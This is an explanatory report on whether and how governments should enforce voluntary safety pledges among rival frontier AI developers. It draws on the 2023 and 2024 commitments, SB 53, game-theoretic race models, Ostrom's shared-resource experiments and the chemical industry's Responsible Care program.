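# Government enforcement as the backstop for mutual safety pledges among AI developers

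## Mutual safety pledges and the ways a government can back them

A mutual safety pledge is a promise by several rival developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to take the same safety measures, each relying on the others to do so. The measures take time and money, so a company that keeps the promise while its competitors break it is at a disadvantage. One common answer is a government backstop, meaning the power to require what the companies pledged and to punish or stop a company that does not comply. The best-known pledges had no such backstop. The United States collected promises from seven companies in July 2023, and Britain and South Korea collected a more demanding set from sixteen in May 2024, but neither set carried a penalty.

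### Frontier developers, safety frameworks and if-then promises

The relevant companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Definitions of the frontier vary. The signatories of the 2024 pledge counted any general-purpose model that can "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, also define it by capability and decline to fix a threshold, since the boundary shifts with the tools and permissions a model has in use. Legislators have tended to prefer numerical thresholds. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and reserves its heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.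 A state that intends to fine developers needs a boundary that a court can apply, though a pledge can work with a vaguer one.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve frameworks describe conditions for holding back a release, and eight describe conditions for halting development.

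Most frameworks center on a conditional promise that if a model shows capability X, safeguard Y must be in place before release. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky gives the example of a model that could talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would not release or even store the model until it could ensure that even a determined user could not get that help from the model, and that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work.

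People who disagree about the danger can sign the same promise, which is part of its appeal. Those who expect the capability soon can expect safeguards soon, while those who think it remote expect to do little more than some testing. It is hard to decide, though, when the condition that triggers the safeguards has been met. A full test would mean asking novices to build a weapon, so developers use easier substitutes, such as questions in biology and chemistry, and take a poor score as a sign that the capability is still far off. But a model that fails in testing may succeed with different prompts or better tools. Whoever runs the tests therefore has a good deal of discretion, and under a purely voluntary framework the company that made the promise usually runs them.

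An if-then promise depends on a fact about the model. A promise can also depend on what rivals do, which this report calls a conditional commitment. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary promises include an "escape clause", under which a company may stop complying if someone who is not complying comes close to building a more capable model. The clause protects a careful company from being overtaken, but one defector may release everyone else from their promises. Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 pledge has such a clause. Each company promised for itself, and the pledges were mutual in that rivals put their names to the same list.

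### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden convened Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House to announce the first list, as the fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records. The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight items. The companies would:

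- have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangers before major public releases (a practice called red-teaming);
- share information on risks with one another and with governments;
- guard unreleased model weights against theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images;
- publish reports on what new models can and cannot do;
- give priority to research on harms to society;
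- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Nothing on the list required a company to withhold a model that did badly in testing. The promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than any then on the market, with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 among the models named for comparison. A company that trailed the leaders could have kept releasing new models without being bound by these promises. Eight more companies joined in September, and the new version of the text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), closed that gap by comparing each new model with the same company's previous best.

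In both versions, the companies intended the commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into ...". The administration also described them as leading to law. The July text calls them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the September announcement, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), calls them a bridge to government action.

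The clause is still loose. It has no end date, so the pledge continues if no regulation arrives. It does not specify whose regulations count, which leaves open whether a state law could end a promise made to the federal government, and no one is assigned to decide when two sets of rules cover "substantially the same issues". The companies also only "intend" the promises to last until regulation arrives.

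The text sets no penalty for breach, names no inspector, and gives a signatory no way to complain that another has stopped complying. A company that broke its word risked bad publicity and the displeasure of an administration that was asking Congress for laws, but compliance was uneven.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The second pledge came out of a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. All seven original White House companies signed it, and so did Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The new signatories included firms from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, so no one legislature could reach them all. Four more companies joined later, according to METR.

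These promises went further than the 2023 list, which had nothing comparable. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how the company would keep its models below them, and state what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risk down.

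Each company, however, sets its own thresholds. It should take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate", but nobody has to approve the result. The signatories share a procedure, but two of them can follow it faithfully and end up with very different safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares frameworks that differ in this way. Meta's rules out releasing a model in its "high" risk band and calls for a stop to development in the "critical" band. At the top of its scale, NVIDIA's requires a detailed risk assessment approved by an independent committee, such as the company's own AI ethics committee. If a mutual pledge means that rivals take the same measures, the Seoul commitments are one only in a weak sense.

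The companies may also revise their approach, provided they publish their reasons. This pledge, too, has no inspector and no penalty for breach. The companies promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help judge whether a company follows its own framework, so a company could keep that promise by reporting that no outsider does.

Some who welcomed the pledge expected law to follow it. In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said the commitment "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, thought the pledge helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Unlike the White House list, the Seoul text has no clause providing for regulation to replace it.

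### Three jobs for a backstop

People who say a pledge needs government backing may mean any of three kinds of support, and a law can provide one without the others.

One way a government can back a pledge is to set a rule for all developers, including those that didn't sign. Karnofsky expects any given level of capability to become cheaper to reach, which would bring in new companies that made no pledge. A rule can also set the same requirements for every company, which the Seoul commitments did not.

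A government can also check compliance. Outsiders know little about whether companies follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this is because most frameworks are new, public information is scarce and standardised external audits are lacking. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from an advocacy group, finds that companies have published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approach, but that these sometimes still lack genuinely independent audits. Private auditors could do much of this work, but someone has to give them access. Governments also seem least ready for this job. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and found most of them fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability.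 Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

The remaining job is to punish breaches, with a fine or an order to stop. Only the state can do this with legal force, and it is what most people think of when they hear "backstop". Punishment depends heavily on checking compliance, because a company that expects its breach to go unnoticed has little reason to fear a fine.

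### Degrees of state backing

Governments can put more or less of their weight behind a promise. From the least to the most:

1. No backing. A company publishes a promise, and only its staff, customers and critics can hold it to its word. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy started out this way in 2023.

2. The state as witness. Officials gather the companies and publish the promises along with the names. A company that backs out embarrasses itself before people who could legislate. The 2023 commitments are the standard case, and the White House came back to the form in September 2026 with a voluntary accord, which six AI companies signed, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

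3. General law against deceiving the public. In the United States the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, under a statute much older than the AI industry. The offence is the misleading statement. A company that openly withdraws its promise before acting against it may well commit none.

4. A statute that enforces a company's own text. SB 53 requires the largest developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

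5. A statute that sets the content. The European Union's AI Act lays down safety requirements for general-purpose models, and they apply to a developer whether or not it ever promised anything.

6. Permission before release. The familiar instance comes from medicine: in the United States a manufacturer may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it.

Each step takes a decision away from the company. A developer with no state behind its promise decides what to promise, whether to keep it and what to tell the public. Deception law limits what it may tell the public, and a statute like SB 53 requires it to have a framework and follow it. Once a legislature sets the content, the company no longer chooses its own minimum standard, and under a permission rule it cannot release a model without approval. A permission rule also requires the company to make its case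 first, whereas under the other legal forms the state must prove a breach, usually after it has happened.

Karnofsky, who helped develop the if-then idea and encouraged companies to adopt it voluntarily, thinks pledges among rivals need to be backed by law. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, he values voluntary promises mainly as prototypes, a quick way to learn which tests and safeguards work, and does not expect them to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He also concedes that complete enforcement looks extremely hard to achieve, and that incomplete enforcement could leave responsible companies at a disadvantage against those the law does not reach. Whether a government should enforce a pledge therefore depends on why companies break such promises and how much of that a penalty can change.

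## Why rivals break pledges they all prefer, and how a penalty changes that

Suppose two frontier developers, A and B, promise each other to spend three months testing every new model before release. If both keep the promise, each earns 3. If both break it, each earns 1, because untested models cause accidents and both companies lose customers and public trust. If only one breaks it, that company reaches the market first and earns 5, while the other earns 0.

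A cannot be sure what B will do, but A earns more by breaking the promise either way. If B keeps the promise, A earns 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A earns 1 by breaking it and 0 by keeping it. B faces the same payoffs, so both break the promise and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by keeping it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by breaking an agreement whatever the others do, but all are worse off if all break it than if all keep it. This can happen even if both companies signed in good faith, because each still earns more by skipping the tests.

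Suppose a government can fine a company F for breaking its promise, and p is the chance that it catches the breach and collects the fine. The expected penalty is then p times F, which is subtracted from what the company earns by breaking the promise.

| A's choice | A earns, if B keeps | A earns, if B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 3 | 0 |
| Break, no penalty | 5 | 1 |
| Break, with a penalty | 5 − pF | 1 − pF |

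If its rival keeps the pledge, a developer does better by keeping it too when 3 is more than 5 − pF, so the expected penalty, pF, must exceed 2. If the rival breaks the pledge, pF need only exceed 1. An expected penalty above 2 therefore makes keeping the pledge the best choice whatever the rival does. If the government catches and fines one breach in four, F must be more than 8. If each point were worth $100 million, the fine would have to exceed $800 million, which is over 800 times the maximum SB 53 allows for one violation.

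If the penalty is large enough, both companies keep the promise and neither is fined. Each earns 3, which is 2 more than without the law, so a company can sincerely ask for a rule that threatens it with a fine.

A penalty that is too small can do harm. Suppose pF is 1.5. Breaking the promise alone earns 3.5, still more than the 3 from keeping it together, but breaking it when the rival does too earns −0.5, less than the 0 from keeping it alone. Each company then wants to do the opposite of the other. One can end up breaking the promise and treating the fine as a cost of business, while the other keeps its word and earns nothing. The company that keeps its word is then worse off than it was without the law, when both broke the promise and it earned 1.

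### Hobbes, Olson and the hockey players

Thomas Hobbes made the general argument in *Leviathan* (1651), where he wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He reasoned that whoever keeps an agreement first has no assurance that the other side will keep it afterwards. A power strong enough to compel both sides removes that doubt.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson applied similar reasoning to groups such as trade unions and industry lobbies. Members who share an interest usually won't contribute to advancing it, because each benefits whether or not it contributes. They need to be compelled, or offered a reward that only contributors get. Olson made an exception for small groups, and frontier developers are a small group. One company's breach is large enough for the others to notice and respond to, so Olson's argument for compulsion is weaker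 for developers than for a large group such as taxpayers.

Ice hockey offers the example closest to a race among companies. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, a 1973 paper by the economist Thomas Schelling, opens with Teddy Green, a Boston player who had taken a stick to the brain. *Newsweek* had reported that even after his injury, players would not individually choose to wear helmets. Some were vain or feared ridicule, and many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. Yet in secret ballots players almost always favored a rule requiring helmets, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2005). The rule removes the disadvantage because opponents have to wear helmets too.

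Hockey is an easy case, however. A referee can see a bare head, so p is close to 1, and the league can keep that player off the ice. But an outsider cannot tell from a finished model whether its developer ran the promised tests properly.

### When each company would keep its word if the other did

The dilemma depends on the lone breaker's payoff of 5. Suppose that a lone breaker earns only 2, perhaps because customers avoid a company that skips tests its rival ran, or because its managers believe that an untested model could ruin the company itself. A now earns more by keeping the promise if B keeps it (3 rather than 2), but still earns more by breaking it if B breaks it (1 rather than 0). This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to keep an agreement if and only if it expects the others to keep it.

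The pledge is stable in this game because neither company gains by breaking it while the other keeps it. Mutual breaking is also stable, since a company that starts keeping the pledge alone sees its payoff fall from 1 to 0. A's best choice therefore depends on how likely B is to keep the pledge. If that probability is q, keeping the pledge earns A 3q on average and breaking it earns 2q + (1 − q), so A should keep it if q is above one half.

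An inspector whom both companies trust could supply that confidence without fining anyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same inspector would achieve nothing alone, because once A learns that B is complying, A can earn 5 by breaking the pledge. Penalties can also be smaller in the assurance game. An expected penalty above 1, half of what the dilemma required, makes keeping the pledge A's best choice even if B breaks it. An expected penalty of 0.5 still helps, because A then needs to be only 25% confident that B will comply, rather than 50%.

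Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out the general version while working at OpenAI. They let all the payoffs vary, along with the chance that the other company cooperates, and found five things that make a company more likely to cooperate:

- more trust that the other will do the same;
- a larger gain when both cooperate;
- a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone;
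- a smaller gain for a company that exploits the other's restraint;
- a worse outcome when nobody cooperates.

A fine lowers what a developer earns by breaking a pledge, whether or not its rivals keep theirs. Inspection works mainly by helping developers trust that their rivals will comply. Askell and colleagues observe that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance game, which they call a Stag Hunt, but the reverse does not hold. A government unsure which game developers are in could therefore plan for the prisoner's dilemma and accept that its enforcement may be heavier than necessary.

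Their analysis assumes that companies care only about profit and that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They call the first assumption a worst case and do not believe it. They concede that the second fails in many industries, because latecomers learn from the leader's mistakes. They also note that when companies disagree about what the promise required, there is no clear line between keeping it and breaking it, which a payoff table does not show.

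### Which game developers are in

Executives' statements do not settle whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked if he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) takes the exchange as a sign that each firm would slow down if its rivals did, which would make this an assurance game. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma could say much the same, since it too prefers mutual restraint (3) to a race (1). A company would act differently in the two games only when it is sure that its rivals have stopped and it must decide whether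 to stop as well, and frontier developers have not been in that position.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, why rivals break their pledges depends on how dangerous the technology is. Each of two firms advances until it decides to stop for good, and every advance at the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low relative to the profit from going further, a firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

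A second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster can strike only while the most capable model is ahead of it. Firms can race or "pace", which means keeping level with safety research. The outcome depends on a measure of how dangerous racing is. Suppose that a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 with its own progress and shrinks at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and that safety research moves at half the top speed of development. The measure then has two cutoffs, 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, firms cannot sustain pacing. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both stable, as in an assurance game. Above 1, pacing is stable, but racing regardless of circumstances is not.

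In one of the paper's examples, with a danger of 0.9, a leader that races from the start earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit. If it slows down until its rival catches up, and then races, it earns 0.3396. Racing from the start earns only about 1.5 percent more, so a modest penalty might be enough to change the leader's decision. Without a penalty, a firm that expects its rival to race does best to race too.

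When the risk of disaster is low, firms earn more if both race than if both slow down, so they have no shared interest in a pledge. Game theorists call this a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn 1 each, but unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect to earn 59 each, while two unsafe players can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Once the risk of disaster passes about 13 percent, both do better if both play safe, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

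The distinction matters for governments because the firms in these models count only their own losses, and a disaster would also harm people who have no stake in either company. If the companies all prefer to race, a government that slows them down is imposing a rule that none of them wants, rather than backing a mutual pledge, and can expect them to resist.

A similar dispute concerns states. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), some earlier writers hold that rival powers face a "trust dilemma", essentially an assurance game, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They reason that a race makes war and loss of control more likely, so mutual restraint is the only sound strategy.

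Rivals may also face different payoffs. Suppose that breaking the pledge while the other company keeps it would earn A 5 but B only 2. A breaks the pledge whatever B does, and B then breaks it too, although B would have kept it if A had. An expected penalty above 2 on A alone would make both comply, since B has no reason to break the pledge once A keeps it. The law has to reach the company with the most to gain from a breach. If it reaches only B, a large enough penalty makes B comply while A still breaks the pledge, and B earns nothing.

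### Pledges that enforce themselves

Developers release models repeatedly, so a company that breaks a pledge now may lose its rivals' cooperation later. That risk can sustain a pledge without a government, even with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A and B earn those payoffs every quarter, and each keeps its pledge until it notices a breach, after which neither keeps it again. If a breach goes unnoticed for L quarters, the breaker earns 5 per quarter during that time and 1 per quarter afterward, instead of the 3 per quarter it could have earned by keeping the pledge.

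Let d be the weight that a company puts on the next quarter relative to this one, somewhere between 0 and 1. Keeping the promise forever is worth 3/(1 − d), and breaking it is worth (5 − 4d^L)/(1 − d). Keeping is at least as good if

d^L ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

If rivals notice a breach after one quarter, d has to be at least 0.5, which most companies would easily meet. If they take four quarters, d has to be at least 0.84. The value of d depends both on a company's patience and on the chance that the race will soon be over, which makes the future count for less. A company that discounts the next quarter by 5 percent, and sees a 15 percent chance each quarter that someone wins outright, has a d of about 0.81, so it would break the promise if rivals took four quarters to notice. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that very rapid progress could turn responsible development into something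 like a one-off game.

Pledges are harder to sustain when companies are nearly level, because skipping a few months of tests can be enough to take first place, which makes a breach worth more. If a breach earns 9 per quarter instead of 5, the required d in the four-quarter case rises from 0.84 to 0.93.

Secret training lengthens L because developers can use a new model internally before outsiders know how capable it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's extension of their pacing model to this case, a firm that speeds up in secret builds a lead that its rival cannot undo after finding out. When danger is moderate, pacing therefore lasts only if the lag between internal progress and disclosure is short enough. With a longer lag, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma in which both would prefer to pace but neither can rely on the other to do it.

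An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with employee-level access, could shorten the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms can benefit from committing to such disclosure. But mutual racing remains an equilibrium whatever the lag, so an evaluator can make joint restraint possible but can't guarantee it.

Faster monitoring can backfire up to a point. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that fear their rival may be the kind that never stops. If monitoring is fast, each firm is tempted to carry on until it sees the other stop, so a plan to stop together fails. If monitoring is faster still, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will soon follow. This pattern occurs only at intermediate levels of trust. If trust is low enough, both firms race to disaster.

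Another drawback of self-enforcement is that rivals punish a breach by dropping their own safety tests, which exposes the public to the danger the pledge was supposed to reduce. They may also do this after misreading an ambiguous act as a breach. A fine falls only on the company that broke the pledge, and a court can hear its defense before imposing it.

Governments can also support a pledge that nearly enforces itself. When breaches take four quarters to discover, an expected penalty of 0.5 per quarter of breach lowers the minimum d needed to sustain the pledge from 0.84 to 0.78, even though that penalty is only one-fourth of what the one-off dilemma requires. Discovering breaches in two quarters lowers the minimum to 0.71 without any penalty.

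### Close races and the number of rivals

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far teams would cut safety in a single race with no pledge and no government. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each chooses a safety level s from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams.

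Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team slightly cuts its safety level s, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s times the enmity e. With n teams, the cut also adds risk in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if the formula gives 1 or more. With two teams, maximum enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the chance is 80 percent. With two teams and half the enmity, it is zero.

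The race becomes more dangerous when the teams know one another's capabilities. The winner's safety level is then its lead over the second team divided by e (up to a maximum of 1), so a team that wins narrowly has taken almost no precautions. In the example with two teams, this knowledge raises the average chance of disaster from a half to two thirds.

This is in tension with the case for embedded evaluators, but the models differ in what a team can do with the information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once, so a team that learns a rival is close can only respond by cutting its own safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms keep choosing, so they can respond to a breach when they learn of a rival's progress. A government might get the benefit without the harm if its inspectors checked that a company had run its tests but did not tell rivals how capable the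 company's models were.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing the danger by building trust, merging teams and making agreements to move away from the race's natural outcome. Nothing in their model would make such an agreement hold, because each team's choice in that outcome is already the one that suits it best.

### Punishing every unsafe developer, or only those that promised

A penalty for all unsafe development may also be the wrong policy. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when regulation helps, using an evolutionary model in which developers race in pairs and tend to copy the strategy that has earned others the most. An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one and saves the cost of precautions, but runs a risk r of a setback that wipes out its gains.

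In a short race for a large prize, the outcome depends on two thresholds for r, the probability that an unsafe developer suffers the setback. Two unsafe developers who escape the setback share the prize as two safe ones would, but s times as fast. Safety is therefore better for the pair if (1 − r)s is less than 1, that is, if r is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer can take the whole prize from a safe one, so safe conduct spreads only if r is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent.

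Han and colleagues call the range between these thresholds the dilemma zone, the only range where restraining unsafe developers raises welfare. Above it, developers act safely without being told to, and below it, developers as a group do better by taking risks. In a short race, adding reciprocating developers, which start out safe and then copy their rival's last move, does not change the thresholds. In long races, where income along the way outweighs the final prize, safe and reciprocating developers do much better, which fits the repeated game above.

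A later version of the model, in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), lets safe developers give up some of their own speed to slow an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. When both sides lose the same amount of speed and the sanction is strong enough to stop the rival altogether, safe developers that punish do better than unsafe ones throughout the dilemma zone. Sanctions can also suppress risk-taking where the racers would gain from it. Rewarding safe developers avoided that problem in several of the cases studied.

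A regulator that punishes all unsafe work has to know how large the risk is, which may be unclear early in a technology's development. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose punishing only broken promises. Before a race, two developers can agree to act safely, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept it. If a developer accepts and then breaks the agreement, either its partner or an outside institution slows it down. A developer that openly declines is not punished.

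They compared this with a penalty on every unsafe developer:

- At low risk, developers that openly declined prevailed. The blanket penalty, if it was cheap and effective, suppressed risk-taking that benefited the racers.
- In the lower part of the dilemma zone, developers that kept agreements and punished cheats prevailed. Unsafe conduct was rarer than under the blanket penalty for most strengths of sanction.
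- At high risk, developers mostly acted safely under either system.

Punishment by an outside institution produced much the same results as punishment by partners. But some developers that signed and cheated survived if punishment took a lot of resources relative to its effect.

In this model, a developer gains little by refusing to sign, because developers willing to commit act unsafely toward anyone who refuses. Their promise is much like a pledge with Karnofsky's escape clause. The Seoul signatories, by contrast, promised regardless of who else signed, so a company that stayed out could still benefit from their restraint. If a government had fined only signatories that broke the Seoul pledge, companies would have had a reason not to sign.

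The model is also limited as a guide for governments because it ignores losses to people outside the race when determining whether risk-taking is "collectively preferred". Han and colleagues treat the setback as the unsafe developer's own loss, and the 2019 paper finds the same zones when the racers share it. If outsiders' losses counted, safety would become the better choice at lower levels of risk, and the dilemma zone would widen. The case for letting companies opt out is therefore strongest for risks that fall mainly on the companies themselves, unlike the severe risks covered by safety frameworks.

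### When no fine is large enough

In the two-developer example, the expected penalty had to exceed 2 because a lone breaker gained 2. In general, if a lone breaker earns T, then pF must exceed T − 3. F has a ceiling, since a government cannot collect more than the law allows or the company can pay. Suppose T is 200, because the winner expects a lasting lead over everyone else, and the company has only 100 to lose. Even if the government caught every breach, a fine would have to exceed 197 to deter the company, which is more than the government could collect. Repetition would also fail to deter it, because d would have to be at least 0.99 even if rivals noticed a breach within one quarter.

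Askell and colleagues give reasons to take such numbers seriously. A sudden leap in capability could leave a company years ahead of its rivals and able to undermine them or seize resources. A company that can lose no more than it is able to pay also has reason to underweight the worst disasters. After a catastrophe, there might be no working court to hold it liable.

They note that regulation can work in two ways, by making unsafe development more expensive or by removing it as an option. An order to stop training, or a refusal to allow release, works in the second way. It takes away the gain from breaking the promise, so it can deter a company that no fine would. The government still has to find the breach in time. If it blocks a breach with probability b, and a blocked company earns nothing, then breaking the promise against a rival that keeps it is worth (1 − b)T. With T at 5, the government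 has to block just over 40 percent of breaches to bring this below 3. With T at 200, it has to block more than 98.5 percent.

A government can fine a company years after it breaks a pledge, but a block has to come before the company collects the prize. Blocking is easiest at public release, where the government can require permission in advance. If a company could win with a model that it used only internally, the government would have to know about the training run to block it in time.

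## How pledges fare without a state sanction

Hobbes thought that promises fail unless some power can punish whoever breaks them. Social scientists have tested this claim in experiments where paid participants share a resource, can make promises about it, and handle any punishment themselves. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) compared groups that could only talk, groups that could only fine one another, and groups that could do both, and concluded that self-governance is possible.

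### The shared-resource experiment

In a handbook chapter, *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom 2002), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom describes an experiment in which eight players each got 10 or 25 tokens a round. They could put each token into a private investment with a fixed return, or into a common pool that paid less per token the more the whole group put in, much as each extra fishing boat reduces the catch of the others. They played for real money, usually $15 to $25.

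The group earns the most when its players put a total of 36 tokens into the pool, or 4.5 each. Players who each look after their own earnings put in 8 each, for a total of 64, and the group then gets only 39 percent of the extra income the pool could provide.

The same numbers show how tempting it was to cheat. If the group puts in X tokens, each of those tokens earns more than the private investment by an amount proportional to 72 − X. When everyone puts in 4.5, each player gains 4.5 × 36 = 162 units. A player who puts in 20 while the other seven stay at 4.5 gains 20 × 20.5 = 410, and each of the others drops to 92. Someone with only 10 tokens can gain at most 305. Players with 25 tokens were therefore the harder test, and their groups earned these shares of the possible gain:

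| What players could do | Share of possible gain | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Fine one another, no talk | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, with fines the experimenter imposed | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote to adopt fines | 93% | 90% |

Groups that talked did much better than a theory that treats promises as empty would predict. Those that talked only once more than doubled their earnings, despite a defection rate of 25 percent. With 10 tokens each, groups that talked before every round earned 99 percent of the maximum. Working out the best plan was only part of the benefit. When Moir simply announced the plan in a 1995 experiment that Ostrom describes, play changed for one round and then went back to what it had been. Players who talked also gave their word, and they could scold the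 group if the next total came out too high.

When players could fine each other but not talk, they ended up worse off, because the fining cost more than the improvement it brought. They could see how much each player, identified only by a number, had put in, and could pay a fee to fine that player. Most fines hit heavy users, but some players seem to have fined people they suspected of fining them.

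Groups that talked and then voted for fines had a defection rate of 4 percent, so they had little to punish. They had agreed on what counted as a breach, which the groups that didn't talk had never done, and the vote showed each player that most of the others wanted breaches punished. Some of the difference may be due to selection, since the 93 percent figure comes only from groups that chose fines, and those groups may have been more cooperative to begin with.

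These results count against the strong claim that only a state can make people keep their promises. But the experimenter still did some of a state's work by giving everyone a free, accurate record of each player's investment and by deducting fines from players' pay, so that no one could refuse to pay them.

### Which of these conditions AI developers share

Frontier developers are few, deal with one another repeatedly, and can talk to one another. Six of the largest US companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Ostrom's list of conditions that favor self-government includes experience of organizing together and dependence on the resource for a living.

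AI developers lack many of the other conditions on the list. Users of a shared resource organize more easily if they can easily get reliable indicators of its condition and agree on how their actions affect one another. Developers disagree about how dangerous their models are and cannot watch each other's training runs. The list also includes trust and patience, which a close race erodes. Users tend to organize only after they have seen serious scarcity, which in AI could mean waiting for serious harm.

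Developers also have no way to fine each other, and if they respond to a breach by dropping their own precautions, the public shares the risk. In the laboratory games, overuse harmed only the players. Ostrom gives outside authorities a larger role when a group's activities harm people outside it, as the severe risks in safety frameworks could.

State management can still be worse than self-government. Ostrom cites Lam's 1998 analysis of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, some governed by farmers and others run by a government agency. The farmers' systems were in better repair, supplied more water and produced more crops, although many had headworks of mud, trees and stones. The farmers appointed monitors and punished rule-breakers themselves. They also had long-standing authority to make and enforce rules. It is also easier to see who is taking water than who has skipped a safety test.

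### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

Chemical manufacturers are a closer match for AI developers, because they compete with each other and their accidents kill outsiders. In the 1980s favorable opinion of the US industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The industry's trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

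Each company chose its own targets, as the Seoul signatories did. It graded its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the program, but it had never done so at the time of the best-known study. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

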